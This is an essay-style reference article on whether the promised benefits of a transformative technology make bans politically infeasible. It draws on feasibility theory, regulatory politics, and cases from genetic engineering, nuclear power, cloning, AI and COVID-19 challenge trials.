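# Whether Promised Benefits Make It Politically Impossible to Ban a Transformative Technology

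## What a ban is and what makes one politically feasible

A technology ban is a law that forbids people to develop, make or use a technology. Governments often ban dangerous products that few people defend, but people disagree about whether governments can ban a technology that promises large benefits, such as cures, wealth or national power. Some say no government can ban such a technology, or at least keep it banned. Others say governments have done so repeatedly. Both sides can cite genetic engineering. Patients almost everywhere inject insulin made by engineered bacteria, while many governments bar farmers from planting engineered crops. Any account of whether promised benefits protect a technology from a ban has to explain both facts.

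Whether a ban can pass and last is separate from whether it is wise. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, makes the same distinction for politics in general, treating an outcome's feasibility as independent of its desirability and of the risks in pursuing it.

### Bans, moratoria and weaker measures

A ban in the strict sense has no end date, though it can be very narrow. Oakland, California, banned facial recognition in 2019, but only for the city's own departments. Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, took that ban as a sign of things to come. A moratorium is a halt that its makers declare temporary, whether a legislature imposes it or researchers agree on it among themselves. In 1974, a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until a conference could weigh the risks. The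 difference depends on what the makers declare, not on how long the halt lasts, since a legislature can renew a moratorium for decades or repeal a ban within a year.

A de facto moratorium is a halt with no law behind it. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although its legislation allowed approvals throughout. A funding bar is milder, because it withholds public money but leaves the activity legal. Since 1996 the US Congress has refused federal health funds for research that destroys human embryos, but federal law still allows privately funded laboratories to do it. Many bans also contain a carve-out, an exception for a favoured use. British law forbids placing a cloned embryo in a womb but allows licensed laboratories to create such embryos for research.

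Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) uses a broader term, "restraint", for any decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Restraint includes projects that governments dropped over cost or bureaucratic infighting. Those cases are evidence against the idea that every possible invention eventually gets built, but they are weaker evidence on whether a legislature can forbid something people want.

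"Transformative" is a looser term than any of these. Here it means a technology whose supporters expect it to change a large part of medicine, the economy or war, so that a country without it would fall visibly behind. The definition uses expectations at the time of the decision because counting only technologies that later proved their worth would leave out the most successful bans. Nobody can prove the worth of a technology that nobody may build. Maas warns of a related error, in which people forget proposals that nobody built or assume afterwards that they could never have worked. But promoters forecast revolutions freely, and accepting every forecast would fill the record with weak technologies that could be banned with little sacrifice.

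### Three tests of feasibility

In everyday politics, people often call a proposal "infeasible" to dismiss it without discussing its merits. Philosophers have tried to define the word precisely. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They distinguish a categorical test from a comparative one, which ranks options as more or less feasible. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) describes the constraints behind the two tests. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, which include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation, make it less likely. All soft constraints can in principle change.

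No law of nature stops a parliament from voting for a ban, so "politically impossible" can only mean very improbable for a particular actor at a particular time. The choice of actor matters because, on this account, an actor is constrained by other people's unwillingness but not by its own. A minister who wants a ban but lacks the votes is constrained. A parliament that could pass the ban but prefers economic growth is choosing not to, so it is misleading to call the ban impossible for that parliament.

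Feasibility also depends on the time frame. Lawford-Smith gives the example of someone who speaks no Portuguese but could enrol in a class today and so speak it later. A ban that has no chance of being adopted this year may have a good chance after an accident or a change of government.

A ban faces several kinds of soft constraints. Its sponsors have limited votes, money and attention. Voters and firms will accept some divisions of gains and losses but not others. Constitutions, courts and treaties completely rule out some ways of enacting a ban. A claim that a ban is infeasible is hard to assess until the person making it says which of these constraints would prevent the ban.

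Feasibility also depends on what happens after enactment. Philosophers commonly require a feasible arrangement to be accessible, meaning that people can get to it from where they are, and stable, meaning that they can keep it going. In 2012 Jurgen De Wispelaere and José Noguera made a comparable division for basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. *Assessing Basic Income Feasibility*, a study of Belgian political parties, explains that their scheme separates constraints that operate before a policy takes effect from those that operate afterwards, and identifiable actors such as parties and officials from the diffuse public. In *Basic Income Experiments*, Duerr (2018) calls feasibility before a policy takes effect "achievability" and feasibility afterwards "viability".

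For bans it helps to split the "after" once more, which gives three tests:

- Adoption: can a government enact the ban?
- Durability: does the ban survive new governments, new evidence and continued lobbying?
- Compliance: do people obey it, or do they carry on in secret or abroad?

A ban can pass one of these and fail another. American Prohibition met the country's highest bar for adoption, a constitutional amendment, but drinkers and smugglers flouted it on a large scale from 1920, and a second amendment repealed it in 1933. Maas mentions a case in which people complied with a ban that had never been adopted. For centuries, nobody in England pursued the mechanised sawmill because of a widespread, mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed it.

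Each test can be misread. On adoption, De Wispelaere and Noguera warn of "cheap" support, which comes from people with little power or from parties that will drop the idea once in office. An opposition party's pledge to ban something deserves the same suspicion. On durability, De Wispelaere and Morales (2015) asked whether a bill of rights with strong judicial review could protect a basic income from later governments, and advised its supporters not to rely on constitutional mechanisms alone. American prohibition, a constitutional amendment that was later repealed, supports their advice. Compliance is the easiest of the three to misread, because people readily obey a ban on something they do not want, so a ban tests compliance only if somebody has a reason to break it.

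### Who pays and who lobbies

The best-known account of why some regulations pass and others fail comes from the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). As DeLong summarises it in *Models of Regulation* (1982), the kind of politics a policy produces depends on whether its benefits and its costs are each spread across the population or concentrated on identifiable groups. Wilson thought the prevailing theory, that regulated industries capture their regulators, was much too simple. The examples in the table illustrate how a ban could fall under each heading.

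| Wilson's name | Who gains from the policy | Who pays for it | A ban of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian politics | The public | The public | Private fireworks |
| Interest-group politics | A small group | Another small group | A new product that would ruin an established trade |
| Client politics | A small group | The public | A cheap import that competes with a few domestic makers |
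| Entrepreneurial politics | The public | A small group | A polluting chemical that two or three firms produce |

Bans that aim to protect the public from a risky technology usually fall in the last row. Its name reflects the need for somebody, perhaps a politician or a campaigner, to organise people who have not organised themselves.

An invented example shows why organisation matters so much. Suppose a ban costs one firm 50 million euros a year and costs ten million consumers 5 euros a year each, which is also 50 million in total. Suppose too that a campaign costing 2 million euros would raise the chance of defeating the ban by ten percentage points. The campaign is worth a tenth of 50 million to the firm, or 5 million in the first year alone, so the firm has reason to fund it. The consumers could fund the same campaign with 20 cents each, and each would gain 50 cents on average. But each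 consumer gets that 50 cents whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution changes the result, so most won't contribute. The legislature then hears from the firm but not from the consumers, who bear half of the total loss.

People who favour a restriction can lose for the same reason. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter in a Princeton course text on political analysis, cites polls in which about 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted stronger background checks at American gun shows. The National Rifle Association, a well-organised group that works to limit gun restrictions, opposed the proposal, and Congress voted it down several times. The chapter adds that politicians will respond to an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry enough to vote on the issue. Bans on technologies that frighten or disgust people may depend heavily on that exception.

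*Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects to Wilson's scheme because the spread of costs and benefits is partly a product of politics, since lawmakers decide who bears the costs. It instead sorts policies by whether supporters and opponents have organised, but organisation is closer to what the scheme was meant to explain. The legal scholar Peter Schuck raises an objection that matters more for new technologies. He asks what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, a question DeLong calls crucial.

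### Promised benefits, delivered benefits and substitutes

Schuck's question describes the usual situation of a technology still in the laboratory. A delivered benefit already goes to identifiable people, who would lose it under a ban. They can notice the loss, blame a politician for it and join with others affected. Along with the firms and workers who supply them, they form a constituency, meaning people or firms with enough at stake to organise for or against a technology. A promised benefit is a forecast, and someone who will fall ill in fifteen years, and whom the banned research would have cured, feels healthy today and has no reason to write to a politician. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes this point about future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are.

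Uncertainty also lowers the stakes for those who do know they could lose from a ban. If the product of the firm in the example is still only a plan, with a one-in-ten chance of ever earning the 50 million, the firm's expected loss from the ban falls to 5 million a year. A campaign that improves the odds of avoiding the ban by ten percentage points is then worth only half a million in the first year, so a firm that considers only that year will not pay 2 million for it.

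Officials face a similar imbalance. In DeLong's account of Wilson's book, staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, thought of a catastrophe as "thalidomide babies" or the approval of a drug that turned out to cause cancer. (Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960.) They did not count the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved in the same way. An agency with that outlook can hold a technology back for years without formally banning it.

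Promised benefits can still be politically powerful in some cases. People who already have a fatal disease know that a cure would help them, and they can campaign for it before it exists. Researchers and investors have jobs and money at stake long before the first sale. Forecast benefits also have no upper limit, and a one-in-ten chance of 5 billion is worth more than a certain 50 million, provided that someone believes the figure and can pay for a campaign before any revenue arrives. According to Maas, past restraint seems to have been easier when, among other conditions, a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and had no profitable uses along the way. When a technology does earn money at each stage, its promised benefits arrive gradually, and its constituency grows with them.

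How much anyone loses from a ban also depends on whether a less contested substitute offers much of the same benefit. If another product gives the ten million consumers 4 of their 5 euros, the ban costs them 1 euro each. If the firm can sell the substitute itself and keep 40 million of its 50 million euros, it has only 10 million left to defend, and the 2-million campaign no longer pays for itself in the first year. If a rival sells it, the firm still loses all 50 million and the rival has a motive to lobby for the ban, which moves the dispute into Wilson's interest-group politics. Toyama appeals to a substitute in asking whether one-hour delivery is worth a sky full of drones when parcels already arrive in a day or two. That argument works for parcels, but when a technology promises to treat a disease that has no treatment, there may be no substitute.

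### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology's constituency grows with use, so timing affects all of these calculations. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the problem in a 1980 passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

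Early in a technology's development, opposition to a ban is weak because nobody depends on the technology yet, but the case for a ban is also weak because nobody can point to a victim. The benefits are also uncertain at this stage, so disputes often set one forecast against another. Later there may be real victims, but by then there are also users, factories and jobs that depend on the technology.

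Collingridge's own remedies were mostly ways to keep decisions reversible. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping a range of technical options open, managing entrenchment and making systems less sensitive to error. A country that has maintained alternatives to a technology can use them if it later decides to ban that technology. A moratorium is another possible answer, since it halts work while the constituency is small and leaves the final decision for later. But people learn many of a technology's effects only by using it, so a moratorium can also delay the evidence needed to decide whether to lift it.

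Toyama would accept that drawback. When a technology's effects are uncertain, Toyama would make companies seek permission first, because they have the money to outlast the news cycle and the energy of activists. Toyama adds that digital technologies are especially hard to recall. Nuclear weapons take large resources to build and test, whereas hackers stole techniques from the US National Security Agency, and anyone with an internet connection can now get the software.

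## The view that promised benefits make bans impossible

On Collingridge's account, a technology is easiest to control while it is young. Some writers think that even then nobody can ban a technology that promises enough. They argue that a possible cure, or a large gain in wealth, attracts the support needed to defeat a ban long before anyone receives the benefit. Their argument has four premises:

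1. People want the benefit badly.
2. Elected governments cannot refuse voters something they want that badly.
3. Countries and firms that refuse the benefit lose to rivals that accept it.
4. Researchers and customers can easily hide the work or take it abroad.

If voters will not tolerate a ban, parliament never adopts it or soon repeals it. If rivals pull ahead, a government that adopted a ban drops it to avoid falling further behind. If people can hide or move the work, they ignore the ban even though it remains law. Any one of these would make a ban fail, so a critic who shows that a parliament passed and kept a ban must still show that people obeyed it. All three depend on strong demand for the benefits, because people who only mildly want them will not change their votes or break the law to get them.

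### Longevity and the voters

Good health and long life are probably the hardest benefits for a politician to oppose. Fred Iklé, a former undersecretary of defense in the Reagan administration, argued this around 2000 in *The Deconstruction of Death*, an essay on the politics of biotechnology in The National Interest. He wrote that democratic governments "cannot oppose" longevity combined with good health, and asked who would want to block a cure for Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. He also expected scientists to go beyond cures and past any line that churches, ethicists or politicians tried to draw, partly through small projects that alarm nobody. His example was research linking living nerve cells to computers, whose stated aims were modest enough that it could attract money without provoking a moratorium.

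People do not yet know which diseases they will get, but nearly everyone expects to grow old, so nearly every voter can see a personal stake in a drug that slows ageing.

Iklé thought that voters sometimes reject useful technologies. Many American communities fiercely rejected fluoride in their drinking water, which he regarded as proven and harmless, and Europeans refused genetically modified food. He argued that promoters of a technology in a democracy must offer benefits "that a large majority of the people truly covets", and that well-fed Europeans saw no need for engineered crops. He predicted that the politics of these crops would reverse at once if a worldwide food shortage caused a serious famine.

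With that condition, the claim about voters is more plausible but covers fewer technologies. It also becomes circular if the only evidence that people covet a benefit is that a ban on the technology failed. Avoiding this requires measuring demand beforehand, perhaps through polls or spending on similar things. And people who want a result do not necessarily want every method of reaching it. Voters who hope for an Alzheimer's cure may not care which kind of cell it comes from, so a parliament can forbid one line of research while funding another.

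### Rivals and entangled research

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy urged scientists to give up research on technologies that could copy themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* in October 2000. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that the world was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same methods. He added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Iklé applied the point about competition to medicine, arguing that if the US Congress banned transplants of organs from cloned pigs, Britain and Japan might allow them, and the approach that gave people longer lives would win in the long run.

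A rival's progress forces a government to drop its ban only if the rival actually goes ahead, its lead is large enough and comes soon enough to hurt the country with the ban, and that country cannot buy the result later. In Iklé's example, Americans could fly to Britain for their transplants until Congress changed the law, and the United States would lose some business but not its standing in the world. Falling behind in a new weapon, or in a technology that raised output across the economy, would be far more serious. Even then, rivals that all fear a technology may agree to hold back, so that none falls behind.

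The fear of losing also depends on the forecast that AI will transform society. Fisher and Severini (2025) observe in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing this forecast itself creates pressure to develop AI first. Governments may therefore race even if the forecast is wrong, and the pressure would ease if they came to doubt it.

Kurzweil also doubted that a ban could have a clear target. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, grew out of a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry. Many separate projects with different goals contribute to it, so no government could end it by cancelling one programme. Medicine also depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing, so a ban broad enough to remove the danger would remove many treatments too.

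This is an argument against broad bans, and Kurzweil accepted narrow ones. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also suggested banning self-copying devices that carry their own copying instructions, since designers could instead make such devices fetch the instructions from a secure central server. Both rules would preserve most of the expected benefits. Kurzweil said that he and Joy disagreed about how narrow the bans should be.

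### Drugs, clinics and travel

Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine, technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, put more weight on evasion. In *The clone wars*, a 2002 debate on the website of the magazine *Reason*, Stock and Francis Fukuyama argued over whether governments should restrict technologies that could alter human beings. Stock predicted that people would learn to modify themselves and wrote, "No laws will stop this." Even Fukuyama, who favoured strict regulation, conceded that no government could stop a biotechnology that proved safe, cheap, effective and highly desirable.

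Stock compared such a ban to the American war on drugs. He argued that if the government could not keep harmful substances from people despite vast resources, it had no hope of withholding something many regard as beneficial. He thought an effective crackdown would need policies so intrusive that they would do more harm than the technology. He also argued that the rich could avoid a ban by traveling. When some American states outlawed abortion, rich women went elsewhere, and affluent Germans were going to Brussels or London for embryo screening that was a crime at home.

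The drug comparison is weaker than it looks. Drugs are cheap to make and easy to carry, and customers buy them repeatedly from sellers who need no qualifications. Fertility treatment requires a laboratory, trained embryologists and parents willing to trust an illegal clinic with a future child. More importantly, drug smugglers sell products that already exist. A ban on an undeveloped technique can stop the trials, publications and investment needed to make it work, so that smugglers have nothing to sell and foreign clinics have no treatment to offer.

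Stock answered that the techniques would emerge anyway from medical research that the public supports. He described embryo selection as a spin-off that leaves no trail and is feasible in thousands of laboratories. Iklé had similarly argued in an earlier essay, *The Next Lenin*, that states could not contain beneficial discoveries in biology and that the methods would spread among hospital laboratories. This argument is convincing for techniques that need only ordinary equipment and published knowledge, but much less so for a technology that needs a rare material, a very large factory or years of testing on patients.

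Stock did not discuss how travel can reduce opposition to a ban. Wealthy people, who often have the most political influence, have less reason to campaign against a ban at home if they can get the treatment abroad. Travel may therefore help keep the ban in law, even though fewer people comply with it.

Stock discussed his book *Redesigning Humans: Our Inevitable Genetic Future* in the MIT Technology Review interview *Choosing Our Children's Genetic Futures* (2003). He said that changing the genes of embryos was not yet safe or worthwhile, but he expected it to become both within a generation. He thought opponents wanted to ban it early because they feared it would succeed, and that a ban would be much harder once people had benefited. His example was in vitro fertilisation. By then about 25,000 American children a year were born that way, and he thought too many happy parents would object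 to a ban.

That example fits the distinction between promised and delivered benefits, and it counts against the idea that a promise alone is enough to prevent a ban. Opponents have good reason to hurry only if an early ban has some chance of working. Stock's evidence fits this more limited view, because it suggests that American politics affected where research happened without ending it. A 2002 attempt to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research in the United States failed, but he said the uncertainty alone had driven a number of researchers overseas, and that there were strong efforts in Britain, Singapore and Australia.

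### Mechanize and the order of invention

The most sweeping recent version of the argument is about AI but relies on the history of technology in general. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. They argue that barriers in its way, including bans, "will only delay the inevitable". The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it.

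They begin with what they call the tech tree, the order in which each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They argue that people discover this order rather than choose it, and they offer two kinds of evidence.

Inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to extract aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through the solution. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and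 the company trained it two years later.

Isolated societies also arrive at similar technologies. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they and the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

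Independent invention shows that a technology did not depend on one person. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have produced aluminium, so a campaign to persuade individual inventors to stop would probably fail. But no law forbade either of them to continue, so their success is weak evidence about what happens when a government, or most governments, forbids everyone to try. A list of independent inventions also cannot include any that a ban prevented.

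The essay discusses apparent exceptions. It argues that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at a similar cost. It considers nuclear weapons a better test, since they have no equal, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit them. The essay calls human cloning an apparently "genuine counterexample", but says that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. It therefore concludes only that governments cannot forgo technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though they may delay or regulate them.

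Some of the essay's examples of failed restrictions support this conclusion better than others. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years as the software spread online. Both cases involved information that people could copy, so they show that an existing design is hard to contain. Nuclear weapons show that military rivalry can defeat restraint, but only nine states have them. Germany and Japan could probably have built them but did not, although American protection gave both a substitute.

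### How critics answer Mechanize

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes the evidence from isolated societies. Mesoamericans knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but they did not use it for carts, wagons or pottery. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push carts themselves. Many societies also never developed a state. Drago has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion to Mechanize's, since he co-founded a company building AI to assist individual workers. Still, the wheel example shows that two societies can reach the same idea and use it very differently. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed Europe far more, partly because a European printer needed only a few dozen letters. These cases weaken the claim of inevitability, but they concern disuse rather than legal bans, so they don't show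 that a legislature can enforce a prohibition.

Drago's stronger objection is that no outcome could refute Mechanize's claim. If a technology arrives, that confirms the theory, and if people hold it back, Mechanize can say its advantage was not decisive. The objection is fair when someone judges the advantage only after seeing the outcome. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by listing in advance which technologies offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Given how they treat cloning, it would not be on the list, so whether the ban on cloning lasts would not be evidence for or against their claim.

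Governments can also help create a substitute. Drago points out that renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors spent heavily on it. A state that wants to ban something valuable could first fund an alternative, which would reduce the demand that the argument depends on.

Other replies accept more of the determinist picture. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, grants that incentives pull societies in a certain direction but notes that the movement can be delayed for a very long time, as when water stays frozen. The Amish, for example, still live without much modern technology. The essay also argues that the route to a likely outcome can matter enormously. Canada and Australia separated from the British Empire slowly and peacefully, whereas Indian independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. *Jan Kulveit's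 Shortform* questions whether the direction is fixed at all, since humanity may become better at acting together and could then choose among technologies.

### Failure or delay

These writers make two different claims when they describe a technology as inevitable. The strong claim is that a ban on a highly valued technology can never last. The weak claim is that a ban can last for a while, perhaps a long while, but only delays the technology. Despite their titles, Stock's book and the Mechanize essay mostly support the weak claim once their qualifications are taken into account, as does Iklé's prediction about the long run.

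Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still holds the view but has moved in the same direction. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought only a slight moderation was realistic. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the pace of improvement, and proposed coordination among democracies and then worldwide. He still rejects a halt, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

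One clear counterexample would refute the strong claim. It would need to be a ban on a technology that many people wanted, that somebody had the means to develop, and that had no close substitute. People would have to obey the ban, and it would have to survive several changes of government.

The weak claim is harder to test because any ban still in force might fail later, so the claim needs a time limit. Suppose a ban has the same chance of collapsing every year. If that chance is 20 per cent, the ban has roughly even odds of lasting three years. At 2 per cent, it has even odds of lasting 34 years, and at half a per cent, 138 years. All three bans "only delay" the technology, since each will almost certainly fail eventually, but 138 years is longer than any politician or patient plans for.

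The ban in this example is certain to fail eventually only because the risk of collapse never falls. If that risk is 10 per cent in the first year and halves each year after, the ban has about an 81 per cent chance of never collapsing. The risk could fall in this way if a good substitute appears during the delay, or if the researchers and investors who wanted the technology turn to other work. The risk could also rise, if another country develops the technology and voters see people there enjoying the benefit.

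## The view that valuable technologies can be banned

Writers who think valuable technologies can be banned point to technologies that governments, companies or scientists held back even though people wanted them. Few of these writers favour bans in general. They argue that governments face pressures besides demand for a technology's benefits, and that fear, professional ethics or ordinary caution can outweigh that demand.

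### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment" in the essay that provoked Kurzweil's reply in 2000. This meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in mind. He acknowledged their promise, and thought genetic engineering might soon provide treatments for most diseases.

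His model was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, which the United States made without asking other countries to do the same. He argued that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so an American programme would eventually have helped to arm terrorists and hostile states. This reasoning counts against the premise that rivalry between countries prevents restraint, because a country gains little from being first if its rivals can easily copy the result. It may even be safer if nobody does the difficult early work.

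The biological weapons precedent is better evidence that countries will adopt a ban than that they will obey it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning the weapons, then secretly continued its programme. The United States also gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and biological weapons offered no benefits to patients or customers. Joy recognised that his three technologies were different because companies were developing them for profit. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work across whole industries, and he expected strong resistance from people who would lose privacy or trade secrets. He suggested new intellectual property protections to win companies over, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations.

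### Fukuyama and imperfect rules

In his 2002 debate with Stock, Fukuyama answered the objection that bans are futile by pointing to existing rules. He argued that societies slow science for ethical reasons all the time. Medicine would advance much faster if doctors could experiment on people without restriction, for instance by deliberately infecting them.

He also argued that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't work every time. Doping rules, for example, are worth keeping even though some athletes evade them. He compared a ban on cloning babies to the law against incest, and thought the ban would still serve its purpose if a few rich people had themselves cloned abroad. His best evidence came from South Korea, where parents used cheap scans and abortion to have sons. At one point the country had 122 newborn boys for every 100 girls. The government then enforced its existing laws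 against sex selection, and the ratio moved much closer to even.

Stock replied that China had also outlawed sex selection but still had 117 boys for every 100 girls. The contrast with Korea suggests that enforcement mattered more than the law, although Korean parents were probably also losing their preference for sons.

A ban's purpose determines how much evasion would make it fail. A ban meant to keep a practice rare, or to mark it as wrong, can succeed even if a few people break it. Joy feared an engineered plague or a machine that copies itself without limit, and a single laboratory could defeat a ban on either. Fukuyama's defence of imperfect rules therefore gives little support to Joy's proposal.

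### Lists of technologies held back

The historical evidence for this view consists largely of lists of technologies that were held back. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, named about ten kinds of technology that she guessed had substantial economic value but that progressed far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, new recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). She also quotes AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who held the opposite view. He expected regulation of AI research to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases.

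One of her medical examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The restriction outlasted several presidents, so it counts as durable. But Americans had a partial substitute, since penicillin cures most strep throats. Most of the deaths were also in poorer countries, whose citizens could not vote in US elections.

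Grace also observes that countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions. Hardly any country pursues genetic modification of people, for example, even though she thinks it would make a country more competitive. This restraint did not require an explicit agreement among countries.

She adds that minor obstacles can delay a valuable technology even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. The delay is evidence against the idea that large benefits inevitably drive a technology's development. It is weaker evidence about bans, because few people in the 1930s knew enough about what penicillin could do to have a reason to fight for it.

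Grace drew partly on a spreadsheet by Matthijs Maas, who has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay sorts some of them by cause. Some were government decisions, such as the Japanese shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms, though historians dispute how complete that ban was. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But Maas attributes only a few of the cases to treaties, public opinion or genuine concern about risk. Far fewer than 160 therefore bear on whether a legislature can ban something people want.

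### Three estimates of the value forgone

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, tried to measure how much value people had passed up. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
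| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Human challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone | Ethics boards get more blame for harm than credit for success |

Each range spans a factor of ten and may still be too narrow. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the same research and puts the cost of restricting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries. The table also covers much more than bans. Italy banned nuclear power by law, but the United States only made it expensive through safety rules, and geoengineering is not explicitly illegal.

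### Human challenge trials during COVID-19

Fukuyama's example of deliberate infection is less simple than he suggested, because researchers sometimes infect people legally. Steuwer's *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing* (2024) describes human challenge trials, in which volunteers receive a trial vaccine, a placebo or another treatment for comparison, and researchers then infect them. In an ordinary phase 3 (final-stage) trial, researchers wait to see who catches the disease in daily life. If one unvaccinated person in 200 catches it during the study, they need 20,000 unvaccinated people to observe 100 cases. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers in a challenge trial become infected, researchers need only 200 of them to observe the same number of cases.

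The rules for these trials grew out of scandals that Heninger describes in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies for AI Impacts. In 1900, the US Army doctor Walter Reed ran yellow fever experiments in Cuba, using a written consent form that stated the risks. Four participants died, and a public outcry ended the study. Between 1954 and 1971, researchers ran hepatitis challenge trials on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. After Willowbrook and other abuses, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which created institutional review boards, committees that decide whether proposed research on people is ethical.

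Heninger argues that a board has good reason to be cautious. Researchers cannot appeal its decisions. The board risks infamy if it approves a study that people come to regard as unethical, but it rarely shares the prestige when a study leads to a discovery.

During the pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. Researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Heninger estimates that replacing the phase 3 trials of July 2020 with challenge trials would have brought vaccines two months sooner. He starts from an outside estimate that the United States lost $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million lives to the pandemic, spreads those losses evenly over 25 months, and counts two months' worth as avoidable. That gives $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives for the United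 States alone. His other method compares American deaths in the years before and after vaccines became common, and gives only about 20,000 lives for the same two months. He thinks both figures are too low. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate study in which the gain ranged from one to eight months.

The two-month figure also assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020. They first had to manufacture the virus to medical standards, find a dose that caused only mild illness and prepare isolation wards. Heninger says this typically takes at least 12 to 18 months, or eight at best, though some supporters thought a few months would be enough. Even on the eight-month schedule, preparation would have had to begin in November 2019, before doctors had identified the disease. Heninger also describes a plan that would have saved six months by exposing volunteers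 directly to sick patients, but he calls it very speculative and says it would have meant ignoring medical ethics.

Accounts differ on who prevented the trials. The Prindle Institute blames medical regulators, who it says thought the ethical concerns were too great, while Heninger emphasises the review boards. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, reconstructs the decisions and describes no refusal by a review board. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they did not intend to run challenge trials. Their phase 3 trials were about to start, and the virus then spread so widely that they had results by November. Johnson & Johnson, which was running later, paid for a virus strain to be produced for a challenge trial, but its ordinary trial finished before the strain was ready. The US National Institutes of Health, the government's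 medical research agency, also ordered a strain. Anthony Fauci, who led its work on infectious diseases, called challenge trials a "Plan C or D".

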